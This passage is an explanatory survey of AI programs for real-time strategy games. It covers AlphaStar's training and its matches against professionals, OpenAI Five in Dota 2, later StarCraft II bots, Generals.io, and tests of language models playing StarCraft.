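The program then had to choose one of about 10²⁶ possible commands. It chose in stages, each depending on the earlier choices. It first chose a type of action from several hundred, such as moving or building, and then how long to wait before it next looked at the game. After that it chose which units should act, and finally a target, which could be another unit or one of the 65,536 points on a 256 by 256 grid.

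Suppose AlphaStar gives "attack" a probability of 0.5, then gives a particular wait 0.4, group of soldiers 0.5 and target 0.3. The complete command has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. The network only has to compare the options at each stage, rather than all 10²⁶ combinations.

AlphaStar's network chose each command directly, without the look-ahead search used by the leading chess and Go programs, because such a search would have needed a good model of what the opponent was doing out of sight.

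### Learning from human games

The developers first trained a network for each race to predict the commands in 971,000 recorded games between players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against "Elite", one of StarCraft II's stronger built-in opponents, from 87% to 96%.

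Networks trained only by imitation reached an average rating of 3,699 on the public servers, above 84% of human players. Two years earlier, DeepMind's networks that learned from scratch had not beaten even the easiest built-in opponent.

The developers also summarized each player's strategy by listing the first 20 units and buildings and everything else the player had used during the game. The network usually received this summary as an extra input, so the developers could later make it play a particular human opening. They left the summary out in 10% of cases so that the network also learned to play without one.

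These summaries mattered most in the next stage, when AlphaStar learned by playing against other versions of itself. In an example from Vinyals and colleagues, a program that has learned to fight well with ground units tries flying units, uses them badly at first and loses more often, so it gives them up before it learns what they can do. To prevent this, the developers sometimes picked a strategy from a human game and rewarded AlphaStar for following it. They also penalised the network for choices that diverged from those of the imitation network.

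The table shows AlphaStar's ratings with different amounts of human data. For comparison, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, the built-in "Very Easy" opponent has 418, and the built-in "Elite" opponent has 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
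| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar was weaker than the "Very Easy" opponent. When training started from imitation of human games, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. It added 464 when AlphaStar was also penalized throughout training for departing from human play.

The experiment used one map, one race and 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of the steps each program took in the full run. It was too limited to rule out a program learning StarCraft from scratch. But it showed that human games greatly reduced the exploration needed, whereas AlphaZero had learned chess without any human games.

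### Learning from wins and losses

AlphaStar received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As in the 2017 experiments, a command became more likely if the result was better than the network had predicted. The developers did not discount the reward, so a win counted in full even for the earliest decisions.

AlphaStar played thousands of training games in parallel, and its network had often changed between playing a game and learning from it. To correct for this, the developers weighted each command by the probability that the current network would choose it, divided by the probability that the older network would have chosen it, with a maximum weight of 1. For example, if the older network's probability was 0.4 and the current network's was 0.1, the command had a weight of 0.25.

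Another change gave AlphaStar credit for good decisions in games it lost. Suppose the network estimates the value of a game at 0, meaning even, and AlphaStar then builds a second base, which raises the estimate to +0.3. It later loses its army in a careless attack, and then the game. Judged by the final result of −1, building the base looks like a mistake. An additional update, called UPGO, follows the game only until the next command is worse than the network's estimate, then uses that estimate instead of the final result. In this example, it stops before the careless attack and uses +0.3, so AlphaStar becomes more likely to build the base. Against a fixed set of opponents, AlphaStar won 82% of its games with this update and 73% without it.

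During training, the part of the network that predicted the result also received information about the opponent's units. This made its predictions more accurate, so it was easier to tell whether a command had helped. Without this information, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. AlphaStar did not need these predictions to choose its commands, so it could play real games without access to hidden units.

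### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Three Protoss units show how self-play can fail. Stalkers are ground units that can shoot at flying units. Immortals are heavy ground units that beat Stalkers but cannot shoot at flying units. Void Rays fly, so they beat Immortals but lose to Stalkers.

A program that trains against its own latest version can cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose it builds mostly Stalkers, then learns that Immortals win and switches to them. Its opponent now builds Immortals too, so the program learns to build Void Rays, and after that Stalkers again. It has won most of its games at every stage, but it is no better than when it started and may have forgotten how to use the units it gave up. DeepMind's October 2019 article *AlphaStar* compares this cycle to rock-paper-scissors.

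Fictitious self-play, an older remedy, trains the program against all its earlier versions equally often. The program then has to keep its answer to Stalkers, because it still plays opponents that build them. But it also spends many games on old versions it already beats nearly every time.

AlphaStar's developers instead made the difficult opponents more frequent. If A is the program in training, it meets an earlier version B with probability

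f(A's win rate against B) / (the sum of f over all possible opponents),

where f(x) = (1 − x)^p. A larger p concentrates the games more strongly on the hardest opponents.

If p = 2 and A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. A therefore meets the first opponent about 1% of the time, the second 28% and the third 71%. An opponent that A always beats has a weight of 0 and is no longer selected, but it returns if A starts losing to it again.

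Always playing the hardest opponents can also waste games, because a program that loses every time learns little. For struggling programs, the developers instead used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. The same three opponents then have weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, so A plays them 18%, 50% and 32% of the time.

In a comparison of training methods, plain self-play reached an average rating of 1,519, close to the best result of 1,540, which came from a mixture of self-play and the new rule. But its win rate against whichever earlier version beat it most often averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. This weakness may not show up in an average rating, much as KataGo's vulnerability to the ring trick did not show up in its rating.

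### The league

Better matchmaking helps only if the right opponents exist, so the developers trained a league. It consisted of 12 programs in training, which were of three kinds, and a growing collection of saved copies.

The three main agents, one for each race, were the programs that would eventually play against people. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past members of the league, chosen by the matchmaking rule. The other 15% were against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past opponents that had exploited their weaknesses.

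The three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, so a surprise attack that worked against no one else was good enough. If a main exploiter won less than 20% of its games, it could practise against older versions of the main agents first. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reached its time limit, the developers saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network to look for another weakness.

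The six league exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could handle. They trained against the whole league, and no other program trained specifically to beat them. Whenever the developers saved a copy of a league exploiter, they had a 25% chance of also resetting it.

The exploiters searched for weaknesses in the main agents during training, as the attacking program later did with the finished KataGo. They also made the main agents stronger. In a shorter experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. With main exploiters the rating was 1,693, and with both kinds it was 1,824.

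By the end, the league had almost 900 members. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three programs in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The main agents had therefore mostly improved instead of cycling through strategies that beat one another. Because the count covers only opponents from the league, it is weaker evidence about strategies that no member tried.

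AlphaStar's training took 44 days. Each of the 12 programs trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors, or 384 in total, so a single processor would have needed about 46 years. Around 192,000 games ran at once. The finished program needed only one high-end consumer graphics card to run.

### Ten wins and a loss

The version that played in December 2018 came from an earlier and smaller league. It could play only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and it could see the details of every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the league trained for 14 days, and each program gained up to 200 years of playing experience.

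AlphaStar first beat Dario Wünsch, a German professional known as TLO, by five games to none. TLO normally played Zerg. Synced (2019) reported that he had practised about a hundred games as Protoss and called his play with that race "not pro level". A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz of Poland, known as MaNa, by the same score. This was a much better test, because MaNa specialised in Protoss and DeepMind considered him one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

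The players had little chance to adapt because they met a different member of the league in every game. A weakness MaNa found in one game might not have existed in the next.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game on January 24, 2019. He repeatedly flew a small force into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar pulled its army back to defend, which left MaNa free to build up his own forces.

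*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives three possible explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa: the program could not cope with the camera, it had trained too little, or it had always had obvious flaws and MaNa had finally found one. Korzekwa considered the first two more likely. This version had trained for only seven days, about as long as the programs that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the programs that beat MaNa. The third explanation is still plausible, since people later saw similar mistakes in the fully trained version.

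The loss also showed that the league's internal ratings were poor predictors of results against people. DeepMind had estimated the camera version's rating at over 7,000 on the company's internal leaderboard, nearly as high as the version without a camera and well above both professionals.

### The dispute over speed

DeepMind attributed the ten wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Its average delay between seeing something and acting on it was 350 milliseconds.

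Many players objected that average actions per minute (APM) were misleading. Professionals issue many unnecessary commands, partly to keep their fingers moving, and TLO's average was so high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly. To test the effect of unnecessary commands, Korzekwa played one game normally and another with as many pointless commands as possible. His APM rose from 50 to 130, and he played about equally well.

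Korzekwa then examined the second game against MaNa in five-second intervals. MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved almost nothing. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it moved individual units, concentrated its fire on vulnerable enemies and lifted others off the ground with a special ability.

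Korzekwa also looked at 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM) in battle. After discounting repeated clicks and commands to buildings, he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds in battle 14 times, and it reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Its commands also never missed their targets.

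The counts depend on Korzekwa's judgement of which commands belonged to a battle, and he said he was not an expert player. Still, the difference is large enough to make convincing his main conclusion that AlphaStar had a speed advantage that could have substantially influenced the games. DeepMind added a note to its announcement saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective commands were sometimes faster than those of both players.

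The limits on the first version did little to prevent this. It could issue up to 50 commands in any five seconds, a rate of 600 per minute, and was held to a somewhat lower rate over longer periods. The developers had based these limits on human players, but people reach their highest rates largely by pressing the same keys repeatedly. AlphaStar could use all 50 commands in the most important second of a battle without wasting any.

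AlphaStar needed more than speed to win. It also had to build an economy, choose suitable units and judge when to fight, and earlier bots that issued far more commands per minute had lost to good amateurs. But a series in which one side controls its units better than any human can is weak evidence about which side made better decisions.

### Tighter limits in 2019

For the second version, DeepMind consulted professionals, including TLO, and changed the conditions.

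| | December 2018 | Summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | all visible units at once | details only within the camera's view |
| Most commands in five seconds | 50 | 22 |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | all three, against all three |
| Maps | one | four |
| Opponents | two professionals, who knew they were playing a program | players on the public servers, who did not |

AlphaStar was limited to 22 commands every five seconds, or 264 per minute. StarCraft II's counter can show a higher number because it counts a single AlphaStar command as up to three actions. Camera movements also counted toward AlphaStar's limit, although the game does not count them as actions.

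According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar was slower than its human opponents with every race, both on average and at its fastest. As Protoss it averaged 205 actions per minute (APM), compared with 234 for people, and exceeded 537 APM 0.1% of the time, while people exceeded 907 equally often. Human peaks still included many repeated commands, so this comparison does not settle whether AlphaStar had a speed advantage. Korzekwa's more useful analysis found that AlphaStar peaked at about 380 APM in the replays he saw from that summer, and not during battles.

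AlphaStar also had realistic delays. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting command, and AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average before looking at the game again. An unexpected event happens halfway through a wait, on average, so AlphaStar's average reaction time was at least 110 + 370/2 = 295 milliseconds, and longer if the waits varied in length.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It did not use a mouse, so it could not misclick, and it could select any combination of its units anywhere on the map. Its developers said it hardly used this ability because it had learned from people, who cannot do the same. However, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed actions in some replays that seemed extremely difficult or impossible for a human.

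TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He also noticed that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. TLO was by then part of the team and a co-author of the paper, so his assessment is not independent, but it is consistent with Korzekwa's lower numbers.

It is hard to tell how much these limits weakened AlphaStar. An imitation network with a camera won 87% of its games against "Elite", compared with 96% for one without. Both stricter and looser speed limits made AlphaStar weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that a faster program may spend its training on perfecting unit control instead of learning a variety of strategies. But they measured the effect of speed in short training runs against other versions of AlphaStar. A program with no speed limit could still be much harder for people to beat, because they cannot match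 its control. The second version also had to learn three races and more maps, so the limits cannot explain the whole difference between its results and the ten wins of 2018.

### Ninety games on the public servers

In July 2019, players on the European servers could agree to be matched with AlphaStar without being told which games were against it. DeepMind had to stop its test of a half-trained version early because players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over more accounts.

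The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. The last column gives the chance, under Blizzard's formula, that TLO (rated 6,336) would beat it in a single game.

| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating | TLO's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 54% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 69% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 81% |

With only 30 games per race, each rating has a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points, so AlphaStar's Protoss play could have been somewhat above or below TLO's level. Its Zerg play was probably weaker than its Protoss play, because the 440-point difference between the two ratings is a little over twice the standard error of that difference.

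All three ratings put AlphaStar in the Grandmaster league, which is reserved for the top 200 players in each region. The widely quoted figure, that AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked players, is less impressive than it sounds because most ranked players are amateurs. The remaining 0.2% of Europe's roughly 90,000 ranked players is about 180 people, and that count excludes South Korea, which has its own servers and many of the best players.

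AlphaStar also made mistakes that strong players rarely make. Korzekwa described games in which it blocked the way into its own base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck to a plan that was clearly failing. MaNa said he could still see some of its weaknesses. Its opponents usually did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to exploit these weaknesses, so the ratings could overstate how well it would have done in a long match.

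### How close AlphaStar came to the best players

TLO was a professional, but contenders for the world title were considerably stronger. Blizzard's formula gives a player rated 7,000 a 90% chance of winning a game against AlphaStar's Protoss version, 95% against the Terran version and 98% against the Zerg version. By that measure, AlphaStar was clearly not at champion level, let alone superhuman. But the best earlier bots had beaten only amateurs, so AlphaStar closed most of the gap to professional play in a single project.

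AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimated that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to strong professional level. This seems right judging by the games against MaNa, but under the fairer conditions of 2019, only AlphaStar's Protoss version came close to that level.

AlphaStar did meet at least one of the world's best players. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* reported that visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California, could play against it in November 2019. Joona Sotala of Finland, the 2018 world champion, who plays as Serral, also tried it there and appears to have lost most of his games. This is a reason not to take the estimates for a player rated 7,000 too literally. But the games were casual, played on the convention's computers without preparation or an agreed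 match format, so they are much weaker evidence than a formal series would have been. The South Korean player Dark succeeded Serral as world champion at the same event, according to Upcomer's *Dark wins the StarCraft II WCS Global Finals at BlizzCon 2019*.

DeepMind does not appear to have arranged a formal match with a world champion afterwards. The company said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge, according to the *Nature* news article that Scientific American reprinted. David Churchill, the contest organiser, called AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game, but said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

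## Dota 2 and the learning programs that followed AlphaStar

While DeepMind was training AlphaStar, OpenAI was training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a team game that grew out of a player-made map for Blizzard's strategy game Warcraft III. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in a formal match, which AlphaStar never did in StarCraft II. But a Dota 2 player controls far fewer units than a StarCraft II player, and OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game.

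### One hero per player

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero with special abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march constantly towards each base, and players kill them for gold, which buys items that strengthen a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base.

Like StarCraft, Dota 2 runs in real time, fog hides most of the map, and an early decision may not matter until half an hour later. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a typical game at 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions for each of OpenAI Five's heroes. The main difference is that a Dota player builds no base and rarely commands more than one unit. OpenAI Five therefore chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each decision, compared with about 10²⁶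 for AlphaStar.

OpenAI simplified the game further. Its program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows 6,188 teams of five instead of about 168 million. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and wrote rules by hand for buying items and choosing abilities.

In Dota, fast reactions matter more than many actions per minute. OpenAI Five took 167 to 267 milliseconds to react to a new event, or 217 on average. People take about 250 milliseconds in simple laboratory tests and probably longer during a game, so the program had a modest advantage. It also received all the visible information at once, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it.

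### Ten months of self-play

OpenAI Five learned without human games. Five copies of one neural network each controlled one hero. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, and it played older versions less often once it could beat them. OpenAI trained no exploiters, the specialised opponents that AlphaStar's developers had needed in their league.

OpenAI rewarded the network for winning and also for events such as collecting resources, minus whatever the other team earned. These extra rewards mattered because the training method discounted later rewards. Berner and colleagues expressed the discount as a time horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and a reward is multiplied by γ for each decision it is delayed. A reward t seconds away then counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value. With a horizon of 3 minutes,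 a win 45 minutes away counts for roughly one three-millionth of its full value. With the 14-minute horizon that OpenAI used at the end, it counts for 4%.

The developers also varied the games to help the network discover useful actions. A powerful monster called Roshan easily killed the untrained heroes, and the network would have learned never to send them near it. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health so that the heroes sometimes won and the network could learn that the fight was sometimes worthwhile.

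Dota's publisher, Valve, kept changing the game during training, and OpenAI kept adding features. To avoid restarting training each time, the team modified the trained network using a method it called surgery. When it added a new input, for example, it set that input's weights to zero. The network then played exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new information with further training. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months.

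OpenAI later trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Surgery had made the project practical but left the original network weaker than one trained with the final design from the start.

### From the 2018 losses to the win over OG

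Opponents could beat early versions of OpenAI Five by surviving the first half hour. In August 2018 it won two games against a team of commentators and lost a third in which the audience had chosen the heroes. It then lost two of three private games against Team Secret, a professional team. At The International, the annual world championship, it lost to paiN Gaming and to a team billed as Chinese Legends. Its three wins that month took 17 to 25 minutes, while its five losses took more than 35. Berner and colleagues explained that the program then tended to seek large early fights rather than gather resources. If the enemy avoided those fights, the program fell behind and could not recover.

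With more training, OpenAI Five learned to avoid fights and collect resources when it was behind. From October 2018 it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams, including two against Team Lithium that lasted 48 minutes. The last two were its 2–0 win over OG, the world champions, on April 13, 2019. A program evenly matched with OG would win 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the earlier wins and the public games that followed are important additional evidence.

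For four days that April, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, usually because they were losing. Without those games, the program won 99.0%.

Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game, and together they won 42. A strong team could win more than once by playing many games, without a special trick, so the totals are not enough to tell whether anyone found a weakness that worked reliably. The best-documented way to beat OpenAI Five remains the 2018 strategy of avoiding early fights and playing a long game.

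Berner and colleagues called the program superhuman. This is probably right for the 17-hero game. Rerun strengthens the case because it beat OpenAI Five 98% of the time, so it should have been a clear favourite against OG even if OpenAI Five was only as good as OG. But Rerun did not face human teams looking for its weaknesses, and the KataGo attacks show that a program that beats one opponent can still lose to another of similar or lesser strength. The result also does not extend to all 117 heroes. In a small experiment, using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%, but the experiment did not continue to a professional level.

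### StarCraft II with less computing

AlphaStar's training needed hundreds of specialised processors, and three later projects tried to reach a similar level with less hardware. Each limited its program's main training to one map and to games where both sides played the same race.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program from the Chinese company Tencent that plays Zerg. The team first copied AlphaStar's league at a much smaller scale. In several attempts, the main program settled within days on one of two early attacks, and its opponents also used few kinds of units. The league played too few games to produce enough strategies to force the main program to learn varied responses.

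The team therefore added variety by hand. It trained six versions of the imitation network on different kinds of human games, such as those with flying mutalisks, and used them as starting points for exploiters. It also wrote a few rules to guide training, for example that an agent that sees enemy flying units should construct a building that unlocks units able to shoot at them. TStarBot-X won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players.

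The Beijing company inspir.ai used even less computing power for its Terran program, SCC. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) found that imitation worked surprisingly well with little data. A network trained on only 4,638 human games won more than 70% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, about the same as one trained on all 105,034 with the same settings. The larger set helped only when the network learned from more examples at each training step.

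In June 2020 SCC beat the professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each. A program evenly matched with them would win all four games about 6% of the time. The players also faced several versions of SCC, so they had little chance to learn its habits. SCC averaged about 400 actions per minute (APM), well above AlphaStar's rate in 2019. Huang, Wu and colleagues objected in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that SCC had no APM limit.

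Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, trained a Protoss program called ROA-Star. They had noticed in AlphaStar's published replays that it rarely scouted well and that Grandmasters could beat it with a cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds defensive towers beside the enemy base. They changed the league so that some exploiters practised strategies with which the main program often won, while others practised strategies it still carried out badly. The team also trained a network to predict what the opponent had built out of sight, and rewarded ROA-Star for scouting that improved this prediction.

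The scouting reward is the fall in the prediction's error over the next 30 seconds. If the network gives an event that has happened a probability p, the error is −ln p. Suppose the opponent has built a Dark Shrine, which unlocks invisible soldiers, and the network gives this a probability of 20%. The error is 1.61. If a scout then finds signs of the building and the probability rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.11 and the program receives a reward of 1.50. The training system can calculate the reward because it has access to the true state of both sides.

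The table compares the three programs with AlphaStar. A training step is one observation that the main program learns from, and some programs used the same observation several times.

| | AlphaStar (2019) | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | all three | Zerg | Terran | Protoss |
| Human games used | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |
| Training steps per second | 50,000 | about 6,700 | 800 | 11,000 |
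| Days of training | 44 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Main human test | 61 of 90 on the public servers | 11–1 against two Grandmasters | 4–0 against two professionals | 35–30 against four professionals |

Huang and colleagues claimed to have used "orders of magnitude" fewer resources than AlphaStar. By the measure in the table, ROA-Star's main program used about a quarter as much training as one of AlphaStar's, and SCC used about a fiftieth. All three projects also reduced the computing they needed by training for one race instead of three.

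ROA-Star had the most demanding human test. It beat herO, then ranked second among Protoss professionals, by three games to two. Three other professionals played it 20 times each and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. It led all of them at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It beat Cyan 12–8 and tied both Jieshi and MacSed 10–10. ROA-Star would have looked stronger than all three after five games against each, which is a good reason to distrust SCC's four wins.

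These scores do not support Huang and colleagues' description of ROA-Star as superhuman. It won 54% of its 65 games against professionals, with a 95% range of about 42% to 66%, and only tied with MacSed, who ranked 39th among Protoss players. The results do suggest that ROA-Star was about as strong as good professionals in this one kind of game, and that those players could not find an easy way to beat it repeatedly.

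### Learning from recorded games alone

Most of the computing in these projects went into playing new games. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested how well a program could do without playing new games. They used about 1.4 million games between people and trained single networks to play all three races on ten maps.

To improve on plain imitation, the researchers trained a network to estimate who would win from a given position. They made the program more likely to choose a recorded command if the game afterwards went better than this estimate. A different version looked ahead during play, using a learned model of how the game would continue and considering only a sample of the possible commands. The three best programs won 90% to 93% of their games against a version of AlphaStar's imitation network that also played all three races.

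Further improvement was difficult. When the researchers updated the estimates to match the new strategy, play got better for a while and then much worse. When they used look-ahead to choose training targets, the network came to repeat a few commands whose value it overestimated. Recorded games could not correct this error because people never make those mistakes, whereas a program that plays its own games can try such commands and learn that they fail.

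The best of these programs had a rating of 1,578, compared with 2,968 for the final AlphaStar. Under the usual Elo formula, it would beat AlphaStar in about one game in 3,000. AlphaStar had used several orders of magnitude more computing, so new games may not account for the whole gap. Still, none of the programs trained only on recordings of human games came close to AlphaStar's level.

### Warcraft III on one desktop computer

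In October 2026 a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented a program that won 90% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent in Warcraft III. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the program trained on a single desktop computer without human games or hand-written strategy. It received lists of numbers, such as unit positions and health, instead of pictures.

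The built-in opponent, "Insane", sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. During training, ToraxXx's system kept adjusting the opponent's income so that the program won about half its games and always had something to learn. In this part of the training, the program played against the same kind of opponent it later faced in testing, although Voss calls the method self-play.

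This is an impressive result for one person, but it does not show much about how the program would do against professionals. "Insane" gets double income but follows fixed rules, and a learning program can search for weaknesses in them over thousands of games. In StarCraft II, for example, TStarBot-X's imitation network beat "Elite" in 90% of games but often lost to people in Platinum, three leagues below Grandmaster. Tencent's earlier *TStarBots* beat even the opponents that cheat but could still lose to people, as Chiu reported in *StarCraft II's best bots crushed by Tencent's AI algorithms*.

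### Superhuman play in a simpler strategy game

A program has surpassed the best humans in Generals.io, a browser game that keeps some of the main elements of real-time strategy. Two players each start with one base on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Their armies grow with the territory they hold, fog hides everything beyond the edge of that territory, and a player wins by capturing the enemy base. The game has only one type of unit and no technologies to research.

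*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The training used no human games and no league, and the only reward was for winning or losing. Random play rarely captures a distant base, so the researchers first put the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart. They increased the distance each time the program could win 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

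The program is superhuman by the standard of a long, fair match. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. Speed does not explain these results, because the rules limit each player to one move every half second.

Generals.io is also much easier to simulate. Straka and colleagues could run over 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, while StarCraft II runs at a few hundred updates per second on a processor thread. Their program had at most 4,761 actions to choose from, compared with 10²⁶ for AlphaStar, so plain self-play is far more practical.

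As of December 2026, no program has shown superhuman play in a full-scale real-time strategy game under limits comparable to a person's. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a related game, with a small part of the game's heroes, and ROA-Star was roughly even with professionals in one StarCraft II matchup on one map. *Learning to Play*, from October 2026, still cites AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as its examples of success in such games. AlphaStar's successors in StarCraft II all trained with less computing power than AlphaStar, so their results do not show how strong a program could become with more.

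## Language models as StarCraft players and bot writers

AlphaStar and its successors learned to play a single game, but general language models have also been tested on StarCraft, in two ways. In some tests, the model issues commands while the game runs, and the best models of 2026 still play like beginners. In others, the model writes a bot beforehand, and the bot then plays without it. After an hour's work, the best models can write bots that beat some hand-written ones, but rarely the strongest.

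### Turning the game into text

A model that works with text needs other software to describe the game and carry out its commands. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TextStarCraft II, an environment that does both. It lists the player's resources, units, buildings and research, along with any visible enemies. The model replies with commands such as training five workers, scouting or attacking the enemy base. Hand-written scripts then determine where each building goes and which enemy each unit shoots at. The model therefore handles macro and strategy, but not micro.

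Language models reply too slowly to direct every moment of a game, so the environment collects several observations, shortens each one and sends them to the model together. The model describes the situation, guesses the opponent's strategy and makes a plan. The software then extracts one command from the plan for each observation. The commands wait in a queue, and the game carries them out while new observations accumulate.

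GPT-3.5's results depended heavily on its prompt. Against level 5 of StarCraft II's ten built-in opponents, it won no games with a basic prompt but half its games with one that took it step by step from an overview to a decision. Even with the better prompt, it won only 8% of its games against level 6.

Ma and colleagues wrote that most of the models they tested could defeat level 5, which is true only if a single win counts as defeating it. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games and GPT-3.5 won 11. None of the others won more than half, and Claude 2.1 won 3.

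The researchers also trained small models on records of GPT-3.5's games. A model trained on all of the games won 28 of 100 against level 5, while one trained only on wins won 48. Training on the quarter of the wins that used the most of the available unit capacity raised this to 54, though chance could explain this last increase. The small models mostly mass-produced one unit, the Stalker.

One of these models, with 1.8 billion weights, was fast enough to play people in real time on a home computer. It lost all ten games to a professional and all ten to a Grandmaster. It won five of ten against a player in Gold, four leagues below Grandmaster, and all ten against a novice.

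Ma and colleagues concluded that the model played at Gold level. But ten games against one person give only a rough estimate. The result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, which corresponds to a rating between about 2,100 and 3,000 under Blizzard's formula. AlphaStar's networks had averaged 3,699 after training by imitation alone, and they controlled their own units.

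Ma and colleagues also argued that language models anticipate threats better than AlphaStar. They compared a game in which AlphaStar failed to build defences against flying raiders with one in which a language model built them in time. These are hand-picked moments from different games, so they do not support a general comparison. The language model's written plan did include a reason for building the defences, which is a practical advantage over AlphaStar, which gave no explanation. However, a model's written reasons need not be the real cause of its choice.

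### More detailed control

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed some of these simplifications in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*. Their environment supports all three races, and the model has to specify which units should act and, if needed, a target location. Long lists of units are hard to interpret as a map, so the software lists each unit after its nearest neighbour. It also combines workers doing routine jobs into one entry.

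In their system, one part of the model writes a plan in ordinary language and another translates it into exact commands. Checks reject plans that break expert rules and commands the game could not carry out. The researchers then trained the model on its own winning games, selecting commands by how much the player's economy and army grew over the next 30 seconds, with later growth counting less. This is a rough measure, because a useless command also scores well if it happens to come just before a batch of new units.

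Training raised the win rate against level 6 of a model with 7 billion weights from 55% to 72%, over about 60 games. The share of its commands that the game could execute rose from 48% to 86%, which may account for much of the improvement. The trained model also won 73% of its games against level 7, the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. As with TStarBots in 2018, though, wins against built-in opponents are weak evidence of how a program would do against people.

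### What a pause costs

In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) objected that most tests of language models treat reasoning as a one-off task and leave out time pressure, which is a serious omission for StarCraft.

Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to reason about its next command. The original StarCraft updates 24 times per second, so 480 updates pass. A professional who averages 390 actions per minute (APM), as MaNa did against AlphaStar, makes 130 actions in that time.

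The pause harms the player's economy moderately. A Terran or Protoss main building takes 300 updates to train a worker, so if it stands idle during the pause, the player loses 1.6 workers and everything those workers would have mined. The model can avoid this by ordering several workers in advance, but must then pay for them early.

During an attack, the same pause can lose the game. A zergling does 5 points of damage every 8 updates, so six zerglings can do up to 1,800 points in 480 updates. A Protoss worker dies after taking 40, and workers keep mining unless the player orders them to flee or fight. Even if the zerglings spend three quarters of their time moving between targets, they can kill 11 workers, which may be nearly all of them early in the game.

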